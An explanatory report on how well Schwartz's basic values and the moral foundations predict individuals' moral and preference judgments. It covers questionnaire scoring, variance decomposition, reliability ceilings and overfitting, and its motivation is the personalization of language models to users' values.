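# How well value typologies predict individual moral and preference judgments

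## The value typologies and how a person is scored on them

A value typology is a short, fixed list of general values, such as tradition, security or care for others, and each person gets a score on every value. The two best-known are Schwartz's basic values and the moral foundations, which psychologists built to explain why people differ in their attitudes and behaviour. A questionnaire that takes a few minutes gives a person between five and nineteen scores. Developers of AI systems are interested in these scores because a language model that has them might be able to predict what an unfamiliar user will judge right, or which of two answers that user will prefer. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how closely people's judgments of concrete cases follow from their scores.

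Developers want such a description because the usual training methods make a model behave the same way towards everybody. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that this does little harm with factual questions, where people broadly agree on what a good answer is. It works badly for career advice or a family quarrel, where a good answer depends on who is asking. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found a conflict between values in a quarter of the requests for personal advice. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, instead of one average user. Some of this work fits a model to a population and some fits it to an individual. Fitting it to an individual requires a description short enough to collect and put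 in a prompt, yet general enough to apply to questions the user has never raised before. A log of old conversations is long, and much of it concerns situations that will not recur. Values look more promising, since psychologists define them as what remains stable in a person from one situation to the next.

### Schwartz's values and their circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published his theory of basic values in 1992. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) restate his definition of values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. This generality distinguishes values from attitudes and norms. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude is usually about a particular thing, such as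 a tax or a neighbour.

The relative importance of values matters because almost anything a person does favors some values over others. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of attending church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. On this account, whether somebody goes depends on how the values on one side rank against those on the other, not on the strength of any one value. It also depends on whether the situation brings those values to mind, which a questionnaire about values in general does not measure.

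Schwartz derived his list from three universal requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, because interactions and groups break down if nobody restrains impulses that hurt others. His ten values were meant to cover all the core values that cultures around the world recognise. The refined theory of 2012 divides the same range into nineteen values. The table lists both versions, with the values sorted into four higher-order groups.

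| Higher-order group | The ten values and their goals | The nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought; self-direction–action |
| | Stimulation: excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| On the border | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
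| | Power: control over people and resources | Power–dominance; power–resources |
| On the border | | Face: protecting one's public image |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability of self and society | Security–personal; security–societal |
| | Tradition: respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition |
| | Conformity: restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conformity–rules; conformity–interpersonal |
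| On the border | | Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: welfare of the people one is close to | Benevolence–dependability; benevolence–caring |
| | Universalism: welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern; universalism–nature; universalism–tolerance |

The rows list the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, in the bottom row, is next to self-direction, in the top row. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, are compatible, and a person can pursue them together. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, conflict because an act that serves one usually thwarts the other. Among the four groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) opposes self-transcendence (the interests of others). The circle also implies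 a pattern in how the values correlate with other variables. If religiosity has its most positive correlation with tradition, its correlations with the other values should fall step by step in both directions around the circle and be lowest, possibly negative, somewhere near hedonism.

Researchers check the circle with multidimensional scaling, which plots each value as a point on a plane and puts two points closer together the more strongly people's ratings of those values correlate. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, applied it to the answers of 53,472 people. With all groups pooled and equally weighted, the nineteen values fell in exactly the predicted order. The fit was looser within separate groups, but only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from the pooled map, and only on one of its two dimensions.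 Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, likewise found that the questionnaire measured the nineteen values and the four value groups consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants. The circle is unusually well supported compared with other accounts of how values relate to one another.

Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour circle, in which each hue shades into the next, and says researchers may divide it into as many or as few values as a study needs. To get from ten values to nineteen, Schwartz and colleagues checked whether each value's definition combined several goals, then looked for the suspected parts in maps from 344 earlier samples. They split six of the ten values. Tradition had been measured partly with items about modesty, which its definition did not mention, so humility became a separate value. Face, which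 had been mixed in with power, also became separate. Stimulation looked as though it might divide into excitement, novelty and challenge, but the data showed no such division, so it stayed whole. The nineteen values are still general goals, but they are narrower, so researchers can use them to distinguish people whom the ten values group together, such as someone who wants a strong state and someone who only wants a safe street.

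### From answers to scores

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with little schooling found this hard. Its successor, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes a person in a sentence and asks how much that person is like the respondent, without mentioning values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) includes the examples "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. Answers run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six options express some degree of likeness, because people tend to think it desirable to hold values and so choose answers at that end of the scale.

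The current full version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Most people finish it in under eight minutes, but even that is too long for large surveys. The European Social Survey used a 21-item version from its first round and moved to a new 20-item scale in its twelfth (2025–26). *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) lists all the items in the new scale. Each value has one item, except achievement, which has two. A respondent's score for power–resources therefore depends on one reply to "It is important to this person to be wealthy."

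Short scales are less reliable. A common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which in practice runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more consistently people answer the items meant to measure the same value. Schwartz and Cieciuch report an average alpha of 0.76 for the ten values with the PVQ-RR, compared with 0.57 with the old 21-item scale. For the nineteen values, the PVQ-RR averages 0.70, but it measures humility poorly, with an alpha of 0.47. Two systems that both score a user on Schwartz's values may therefore differ greatly in precision.

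Researchers score a person by first averaging the person's answers to the items for each value (*m*). They then centre each average by subtracting the person's average over the whole questionnaire (*M*), so the centred score is *m* − *M*. The table shows the arithmetic for two invented people, Ana and Ben, on a questionnaire cut down to four values.

| Value | Ana's answers | Average | Centred | Ben's answers | Average | Centred |
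|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | +1.5 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Self-direction–action | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | +0.5 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Tradition | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Power–resources | 3, 2, 4 | 3 | −1.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Mean of all answers | | 4.5 | | | 2.5 | |

Ana and Ben both average 4 out of 6 for tradition. But Ana's answers average 4.5 over the whole questionnaire and Ben's only 2.5, so a 4 is a little low for her and high for him. After centring, tradition is his first priority and her third. If a family custom conflicts with what either of them would rather do, the theory predicts that Ben will keep the custom and Ana will be readier to drop it. Only the centred scores show this difference. Schwartz's reason for the second step is that trade-offs between values guide action, so a score should show how each value ranks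 within the person.

Centring also discards information about how highly a person rates values overall. Suppose a third person's four averages were 4, 3, 2 and 1, each two points lower than Ana's. Her centred scores would be identical to Ana's, though she described herself as barely resembling most of the people in the questionnaire. Schwartz treats such a difference as a habit of using the scale. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, are less sure. In the five samples where they checked, a person's mean rating correlated at 0.978 or higher with the first principal component of the ratings, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between people. That component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation. Some of it is surely a tendency to say yes, but a person who rates everything as unimportant may really be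 less guided by values than one who does not, and Borg and Bardi argue that the mean can reflect this difference. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), prescribes centred scores for some analyses and uncentred ones for others, so it is worth checking which kind a study used.

A centred score compares a value with the same person's other values, so it has to be compared with other people's scores as well to show what sets that person apart. People everywhere rank some values high. Across the 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study, the median group had an average score of +0.79 for benevolence–caring, −0.72 for tradition and −1.40 for power–dominance. They warn against comparing averages between groups, so these figures are only a rough guide. Someone who scores +0.5 for caring ranks it above most of their other values but would be below the average in about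 three quarters of the groups.

### The moral foundations

Moral foundations theory is narrower and covers only what people count as right and wrong. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004 to explain how moralities can differ so much between cultures and still share recognisable themes. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) retell the example of Brahmins in India, who consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death because doing so breaks rules of purity. Most people in Western countries see nothing wrong with either. According to the theory, people everywhere can develop a concern about purity, but cultures differ in how much they build on it and which practices they attach to it.

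The original theory has five foundations, each named for what it protects and what violates it: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from injury and unjust treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups and institutions together. Haidt and his collaborators left the number of foundations open and set criteria for admitting one, including that people readily invoke it when judging others and that it appears in many cultures.

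The older questionnaire combines concern for equality and concern for proportionality into a single fairness score, but these concerns can conflict. When a firm shares out a bonus, one employee may think everyone should get the same amount while another thinks those who worked hardest should get the most, and each calls the other's scheme unfair. Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality, and built a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, using data from 25 populations. A person can want pay to follow merit and also want society to be less unequal, so low concern for proportionality does not imply high concern for equality.

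Most published findings come from that older questionnaire, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). It has 30 scored items and two extra ones to catch inattentive respondents, such as one on whether it matters morally that someone was good at math. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One care item is "Whether or not someone was cruel." In the second part, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5. Each foundation has three items in each part, which add up to a score between 0 and 30. The form lists the average scores for politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

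Many researchers average the items where the form adds them, which changes only the units. Some also average the foundations. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, a study of relations between groups, reduces the thirty answers to one individualizing and one binding score. Neither procedure subtracts the person's own mean, so someone who finds every consideration extremely relevant will score high on all five foundations, and someone with little interest in morality will score low on all five. The scores measure how strongly a person endorses each concern, and they show priorities only when compared with each other. Researchers disagree about whether answers to the questionnaire sort into five foundations everywhere it has been used.

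The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015 by the political scientist Scott Clifford and colleagues, are short scenarios that each show someone violating one foundation. Respondents rate how wrong the act is. An invented example in the same form is: "You see a man on a crowded train imitating a stranger's stammer until she stops talking." On relevance items, respondents instead report how they think when judging, which they may not do accurately. On agreement items, they say whether they accept a principle. Someone can agree that compassion is the most crucial virtue without having decided how bad it is to mock a stammer, or whether it is worse than laughing at a friend's singing. Only the vignettes have respondents judge a particular case. Researchers can average these ratings into foundation scores, which then summarise judgments the person has actually made.

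The agreement items were supposed to supply judgments in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* remarks that most of them are general statements. The item calling chastity a valuable virtue is one example. A few items are much closer to specific cases. One has the respondent imagine being a soldier who disagrees with an order, and another says it is morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. An analyst who uses a fairness score that includes the inheritance item to predict opinions on inheritance tax is partly predicting an opinion from itself.

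### Value scores, free-text profiles and personas

Two other descriptions of a person are often mistaken for value scores, especially in work on language models. A free-text value profile describes in words what one person values. A language model, or less often a human, usually infers it from judgments the person has already made. Ana's might read: "Puts promises to family before duties at work; forgives lies told out of kindness, never lies about money." A persona is a short, mostly demographic description, such as "a 34-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes Democratic", that a developer gives a model so that it answers as that person would. Ana's value scores, by contrast, would be the column of centred numbers in the table above.

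The scores come from what Ana said about general goals. Everyone answers the same items, so her scores can be compared directly with Ben's. The free-text profile has no fixed dimensions, so it can include an exception that no typology covers, such as the one about money, but its content depends on which of her judgments the writer happened to see. Apart from her vote, the persona contains nothing about what Ana thinks. It works only to the extent that people who share her age, job and party think alike, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that treating groups as uniform in this way invites stereotyping.

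Putting questionnaire scores into words makes the confusion worse. In one condition of their experiments, Poole and Jahanbakhsh give a model what they call a user's full value profile, a text that labels each of the nineteen values with a phrase ranging from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". The text reads like a free-text profile, but each phrase stands for a range of centred questionnaire scores. It therefore contains slightly less information than the nineteen scores, and no information about the user's judgments.

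## What it means to explain the variance in people's judgments

Researchers usually report how well value scores predict judgments as variance explained, or R². Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and R² is the share of that variance a predictor accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 means the predictor accounts for 9% of the variance. The figure depends heavily on which differences between judgments the researcher sets out to explain, so the same prediction can come out at 5%, 11% or 25%.

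### A table of people and cases

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two invented respondents from the previous section, rate how wrong three acts are, from 0 to 10.

| | Keeping a wallet found on a train | Missing a grandmother's funeral for a holiday | Lying about liking a present | Person's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Case mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Each rating is a sum of five terms:

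judgment = overall mean + case effect + person effect + person-by-case effect + noise

Ben's rating of 7 for the funeral can be split into four parts, starting with the overall mean of 5. The case effect is the difference between the act's own mean and the overall mean, which is 0 for the funeral and +2 for the wallet. Ben's person effect is +1, because his ratings average 6. These add up to 6, and the remaining point is the person-by-case effect. Ben is harder on this act than we would expect from his general harshness and the act's general badness, and Ana is softer on it by the same amount. Both rate the wallet 7, although Ben is the harsher judge, so the person-by-case effect there is −1 for him and +1 for her. Person-by-case variation therefore consists of differences in how people rank the cases. Ana thinks keeping the wallet is much worse than missing the funeral, and Ben thinks they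 are equally bad.

Noise is the part that changes when the same person answers the same question again. The numbers in the table represent what Ana and Ben would answer on average over many occasions. One afternoon Ben might give the funeral a 6, one point below his average, because he is tired or has just paid for a holiday himself. That one-point difference would be noise, but a researcher who asks him only once cannot tell whether 6 is his settled view. Separating noise from person-by-case effects requires at least two answers from the same person to the same question, and few studies collect them.

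### Shared and private taste

The best examples of the full split come from research on beauty, where psychologists have long argued over whether taste is shared or private. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and then do it all again a week later. Half of the women rated by their own taste, and their ratings split as follows. (Small effects of the session make up the remaining 2%.)

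| Source of variance | Faces | Abstract art |
|---|---|---|
| Image (case effect) | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Rater (person effect) | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Rater-by-image (person-by-case effect) | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 22.6% |

The case effect measures shared taste, and the person-by-case effect measures private taste. If only these two effects are counted, private taste makes up 36% of taste in faces and 74% in abstract art. The person effect is less clear. A woman who gives every face a high rating may find men more attractive than other women do, or she may just favor the upper end of the scale. Borg and Bardi raise the same doubt about people's mean value ratings. If the person effect is counted as private taste, the two figures rise to 44% and 79%.

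In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed ratings by Australian twins and found larger individual shares. Individual components accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. But they had first excluded everyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, which removes noise and so increases the other shares.

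Such percentages depend on who is asked, what they are asked and how they answer. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared variance exceeds private variance when people judge how masculine a face is, but the reverse when they judge how trustworthy it is. The shared part was also larger when people gave yes-or-no answers. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports a similar pattern. Raters judging the gender of unfamiliar faces agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.79) almost as well as with their own earlier answers (0.87). For dominance, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62.

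Moral judgments are just as sensitive to study design. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, in *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, found that people judging personal injury cases broadly agreed on how outrageous the conduct was and how much punishment it deserved when they answered on a scale from 0 to 6. When they had to express the same judgments in dollars, the amounts became erratic. The choice of cases also matters, because the case effect will be very large for a list that runs from murder to jaywalking but small for a list of acts that divide the public.

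Direct estimates for moral judgments are scarce. When people judge which humans, animals and other entities deserve moral concern, the entity being judged, the person judging and the particular combination of the two account for substantial and roughly equal shares of the variance. For American political opinions, *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy and Instability* (Lauderdale, Vivyan and Hanretty, 2018) attributes roughly one seventh of the variation to ideology, three sevenths to idiosyncrasy and three sevenths to instability.

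Ratings of AI output can depend far more on the rater than on the item being rated. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses raters' scores for emojis that language models chose to match sentences. Differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance among the random factors, the rater-by-item combination for 22.9%, differences between items for 7.3% and noise for 32.6%. These shares are rough because there were only three raters, but the differences between raters mattered in practice, since leaving one out could change which language model came first.

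### Where value scores enter

To predict a judgment from value scores, an analyst needs two numbers for each dimension of the typology, namely the weight that the person gives to it and its relevance to the case. The prediction is the sum of the products:

prediction = (weight₁ × relevance₁) + (weight₂ × relevance₂) + …

Each person's weight on a value comes from the questionnaire and is the same for every case, while the value's relevance depends only on the case. Relevance is positive if holding the value makes the act look worse, and negative if it makes the act look better.

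Ana's centred scores were +1.5 for caring, +0.5 for self-direction and −0.5 for tradition, and Ben's were +0.5, −0.5 and +1.5. Suppose that for the missed funeral the relevance of tradition is +1, of caring +0.5 and of self-direction −0.5, since going on holiday was a free choice. For the wallet, only caring matters, at +1. Ana's sums are then 1.5 for the wallet and 0 for the funeral, and Ben's are 0.5 for the wallet and 2.0 for the funeral. Ana should be relatively hard on the person who keeps the wallet, and Ben on the one who misses the funeral. Both acts average 1 across the two of them, so the sums in this example give no information about which act is worse in general. They give little about who is the harsher judge overall, since Ben's average is only half a point higher than Ana's. Almost all the information in them is about how differently Ana and Ben rank the two acts.

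The same holds more generally, and a little algebra shows why. Write each weight as the average person's weight plus a deviation, and each relevance as its average over the cases plus a deviation. Multiplying out gives a constant and three further parts:

- Average weight × deviation in relevance is the same for everybody, so it belongs to the case effect. Nobody needs an individual's scores to compute it, and asking a few dozen other people about the case would do the job better.
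- Deviation in weight × average relevance is the same for every case, so it belongs to the person effect. With centred scores, one person's deviations add up to zero over the dimensions. This part therefore disappears if all dimensions are, on average, equally relevant to the cases.
- Deviation in weight × deviation in relevance differs by person and by case. It is the typology's contribution to the person-by-case effect.

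So value scores mainly add a prediction of who will depart from the common ranking, and where. The formula makes the strong assumption that everybody agrees on which values a case involves.

Weights can also be estimated from a person's judgments instead of a questionnaire. In *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, Over and Greenberg (2025) had participants rate a set of moral scenarios, then fitted a small regression model to each participant's ratings to estimate that person's weights on fifteen moral dimensions. The prediction has the same form, but these weights, like scores from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, summarise judgments the person has already made.

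### One prediction, several percentages

In a hypothetical study, the case effect makes up 45% of the variance, the person effect 10%, the stable person-by-case effect 20% and noise 25%. These shares are close to those Leder and colleagues found for faces. If a typology captures a quarter of the stable person-by-case effect and nothing else, it accounts for 5 of the 100 percentage points of variance, and its R² depends on what those 5 points are divided by.

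| Variation that the researcher sets out to explain | Points | R² of the typology |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between ratings | 100 | 5% |
| Differences between people on a single case | 55 | 9% |
| Differences left after removing case and person effects | 45 | 11% |
| Stable person-by-case differences | 20 | 25% |

A researcher could also put the case averages and the value scores into one model and report that together they "explain" 50% of the variance. That would be true, but the case averages alone would account for 45%.

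These figures are all correct, but they suit different purposes. The 25% is useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether a theory captures what is stable and individual in people's judgments. A developer who already knows how the average person judges each case, and is deciding whether to have users fill in a questionnaire, needs the 9%, because the scores would cut the remaining variance from 55 points to 50. Studies that regress one opinion at a time on value scores also produce figures of the same kind as the 9%.

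Published percentages can differ for these reasons alone. In one experiment in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, a regression accounted for 53% of the variance in moral judgment. Its predictors were the participants' social conservatism, whether the act was harmful or impure, whether its target was the agent or someone else, and the interactions of conservatism with these two features of the act. Acts against others averaged about 70 on the wrongness scale, and acts against oneself about 37. Much of the 53% must therefore come from differences between the acts, and conservatism's contribution cannot be determined from that figure alone.

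*Moral judgment reloaded* reports a similar percentage for a quite different quantity. Ten scores for personality, thinking style and emotional sensitivity explained 50.5% of the variance in people's mean judgments across a set of moral dilemmas. Averaging removes the case effect and most of the person-by-case effect and noise, leaving mainly a person's general readiness to accept harm. A high R² for these means therefore doesn't show which dilemmas a person would judge differently from other people.

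### The ceiling set by unreliable answers

Nobody can predict noise, from values or from anything else. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is not noise, and the usual way to estimate it for a judgment is retest reliability, the correlation between the answers people give to the same question on two occasions. Noise in either the value scores or the judgments shrinks the correlation between them, according to the attenuation formula:

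observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the judgments)

If the true correlation between value scores and judgments is 0.5, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the judgments 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32. R² falls from 0.25 to 0.10. With these measures, even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.63. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same reasoning to work out the closest match neural networks could achieve to people's ratings of how authentic images look, given that both the ratings and the networks' predictions are noisy.

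Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse to correct a correlation for measurement error. The result is a reasonable estimate of how strongly values and judgments would correlate if both were measured without error. It doesn't show how well a developer can predict answers from the questionnaire, because the developer has only the noisy scores.

Moral judgments are not perfectly reliable, and the best evidence of how unreliable they are comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody can save several people by causing the death of one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six of these dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The retest correlation for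 single dilemmas ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.66. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching from approval to opposition or the reverse.

A retest correlation of 0.66 means that about a third of the variance between people on such a dilemma is noise. If a value's true correlation with the judgment is 0.5, its expected R² is about 13% on the full questionnaire and 9% on the old 21-item scale, given the average reliabilities that Schwartz and Cieciuch report for the ten values.

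The participants may have changed their ratings because they had thought the matter over, in which case the changes would not be noise. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round and got usable answers from 241 people. A considered change of mind should last, but those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% said that they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. Ratings did become somewhat more stable, with a mean correlation of 0.74 between the second and third rounds.

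The earlier *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017) tested 122 adults in two sessions. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, it used five dilemmas with yes-or-no answers, left at least eight days between sessions and also found a correlation of 0.66. The two results are not directly comparable, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five dilemmas. An average should be at least as stable as a single answer, so the correlation for single answers was probably below 0.66.

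In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that answers to dilemmas about killing one person to save five were about as stable as answers to the items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and of another morality questionnaire, so the dilemmas do not seem unusually hard to answer consistently. The foundation scores are not very stable either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retest correlations for them, from 0.68 to 0.82 and from 0.46 to 0.75.

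Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked for choices instead of ratings. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and decided who should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and obesity. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. For each repeated pair, a participant's score was the percentage of times they made their more frequent choice, so it could not fall below 50%. Among the 52 people in the analysis, the score was about 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs.

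Even somebody who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give conflicting answers on about a quarter of all pairs of occasions. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights for the patients' features, in the same weight-times-relevance form as above, and found that choices between patients with similar totals were less stable. Participants also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. This is a problem for value typologies, because differences in people's values can only help predict judgments where people disagree, and those cases have the lowest ceiling on prediction.

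The same data can be used to compare how much a person disagrees with others and with their own earlier choices. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and applied the models to every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same participant agreed on 80% of pairs on average. Models of two different participants, each trained on all of that participant's sessions, agreed on 73%. The gap understates how individual the choices are, because the models trained on all sessions had less error. But modelling error cannot account for all the disagreement within a person, because models from different sessions agreed on 89% of pairs for a simulated participant who always followed fixed rules.

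### Why sums are easier to predict than single judgments

Averaging ratings over people or over acts cancels noise. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from one random half of the participants correlated at 0.976 with the other half's, although a single participant's ratings correlated only about 0.40 with other participants' ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings as *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *r* is the reliability of one rating. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the formula to ratings of how safe places look in pictures. The highest correlation any model could reach with those ratings rises from 0.37 with one rating per picture to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

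A ceiling of this kind applies only to predictions of the average rating. It counts all disagreement between raters as noise, including disagreement that would persist if they rated the pictures again. A model predicting one particular rater needs to capture that persistent disagreement, and it can exceed the ceiling if it has information about that rater.

Averaging over acts is more relevant to value scores. Suppose 25 acts each correlate 0.2 with people's tradition scores and 0.2 with one another. The tradition score then accounts for 4% of the variance in any one act. Its correlation with the sum of all 25 is 0.2 × √(25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.42, so it accounts for 17% of the variance in the sum. Each single act is still as hard to predict as before, but the causes specific to each act, such as an illness on the day of a church service, largely cancel in the sum, while the influence of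 tradition adds up.

The sum has to cover acts for which the same values matter. In the worked example with shares of 45, 10, 20 and 25, averaging over 25 assorted cases would leave the person effect at 10 points but cut the person-by-case effect from 20 to 0.8 and the noise from 25 to 1. The average would reliably measure general harshness but lose almost everything that value scores are supposed to explain. Whichever acts are summed, a chatbot user asks about one situation at a time, so an R² for the sum is a poor guide to how well value scores would serve that user.

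### Testing a prediction on new data

A regression uses the weights that best fit its sample, so it fits chance patterns along with real ones. Even meaningless predictors therefore yield a positive R² in that sample. With *k* such predictors and *n* people, the expected R² is *k* / (*n* − 1). Nineteen columns of random numbers would, on average, "explain" about 19% of the variance in 100 people's judgments.

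*Moral judgment reloaded* reports that ten scores explained 50.5% of the variance, but its test statistic implies a sample of about 40 people. In a sample that small, ten random predictors would be expected to explain 26%. The standard adjustment for the number of predictors lowers the 50.5% to about 33%. Only three of the ten scores were statistically significant on their own.

*Morality on the road*, a study of judgments about minor traffic incidents, has an even clearer example. The same 23 terms gave an R² of about 0.49 for a scenario at an intersection and 0.08 for one with a dog. With some 270 participants, chance alone would produce an R² of 0.08. The paper reports both figures but then retests its hypotheses only on the intersection scenario, so a reader may remember only the better of the two results.

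Out-of-sample prediction guards against overfitting. The researcher fits the weights on one part of the data, predicts the judgments in the other part, and compares the squared errors with those from guessing the mean. The resulting R² can be negative if the weights mostly capture chance patterns. Studies with language models often use measures of information instead of R², but these also need to be calculated on new data. The researcher can hold back some of the people, to test whether the weights work for new people, or some of the cases, to test whether they work for new questions. A developer usually needs both tests.

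Estimates of the ceiling can go wrong in the same way. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that a ceiling computed from the same annotations used to evaluate the model will fit the noise in those annotations. Its method splits each item's annotators into two groups, computes the ceiling from one and scores the model on the other. If a model still clearly beats the ceiling, the paper treats this as a sign of an error, such as leaked test data, and never as proof of superhuman performance.

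### What a small R² means for groups

Suppose a value score passes all these tests and accounts for 5% of the differences between people's judgments of some case, which is a correlation of 0.22. This helps very little in predicting an individual's judgment. The typical error is about 2.5% smaller than if we guessed the mean for everybody, and a person in the upper half on the value has a 57% chance of being in the upper half on the judgment, assuming both are normally distributed. The same correlation can matter a good deal for large groups. The average judgment of the fifth of people who score highest on the value will differ from that of the lowest fifth by about 0.6 standard deviations. A broadcaster could use this difference when deciding whether a joke about funerals will offend a traditional audience.

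## How well Schwartz values predict attitudes, moral opinions and behaviour

Schwartz values predict people's general attitudes better than they predict people's actions on a particular occasion. Value scores typically account for 5% to 25% of the differences between people when an outcome combines many answers, such as a scale of environmental habits, but closer to 2% to 5% for a single act. Both ranges come from studies that compare people on one outcome at a time. These studies do not directly show how well values predict the way each person ranks a set of cases, which is what a developer would most like to know.

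### Values that promote an act and values that inhibit it

Most acts serve some values at the expense of others, so Schwartz's theory treats behaviour as a trade-off between the values that promote an act and those that inhibit it. *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, by Feldman, Chao and colleagues, applies this to lying, cheating, bribery and similar misconduct. Self-enhancement should promote such acts, because people who put wealth and success first have something to gain at others' expense. Conservation should inhibit them by making people attentive to rules and to the penalties for breaking them, and self-transcendence should inhibit them by making people reluctant to hurt anyone.

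Which values restrain misconduct therefore depends on the type of misconduct. Padding an expenses claim breaks a rule but hurts nobody in particular, so conservation should restrain it more than self-transcendence does. Openness to change can either promote or inhibit misconduct. An independent-minded person may ignore a rule they think pointless but refuse to cheat at a puzzle because cheating would spoil the challenge. In the formula from the previous section, values that inhibit an act have positive relevance to its wrongness, and values that promote it have negative relevance.

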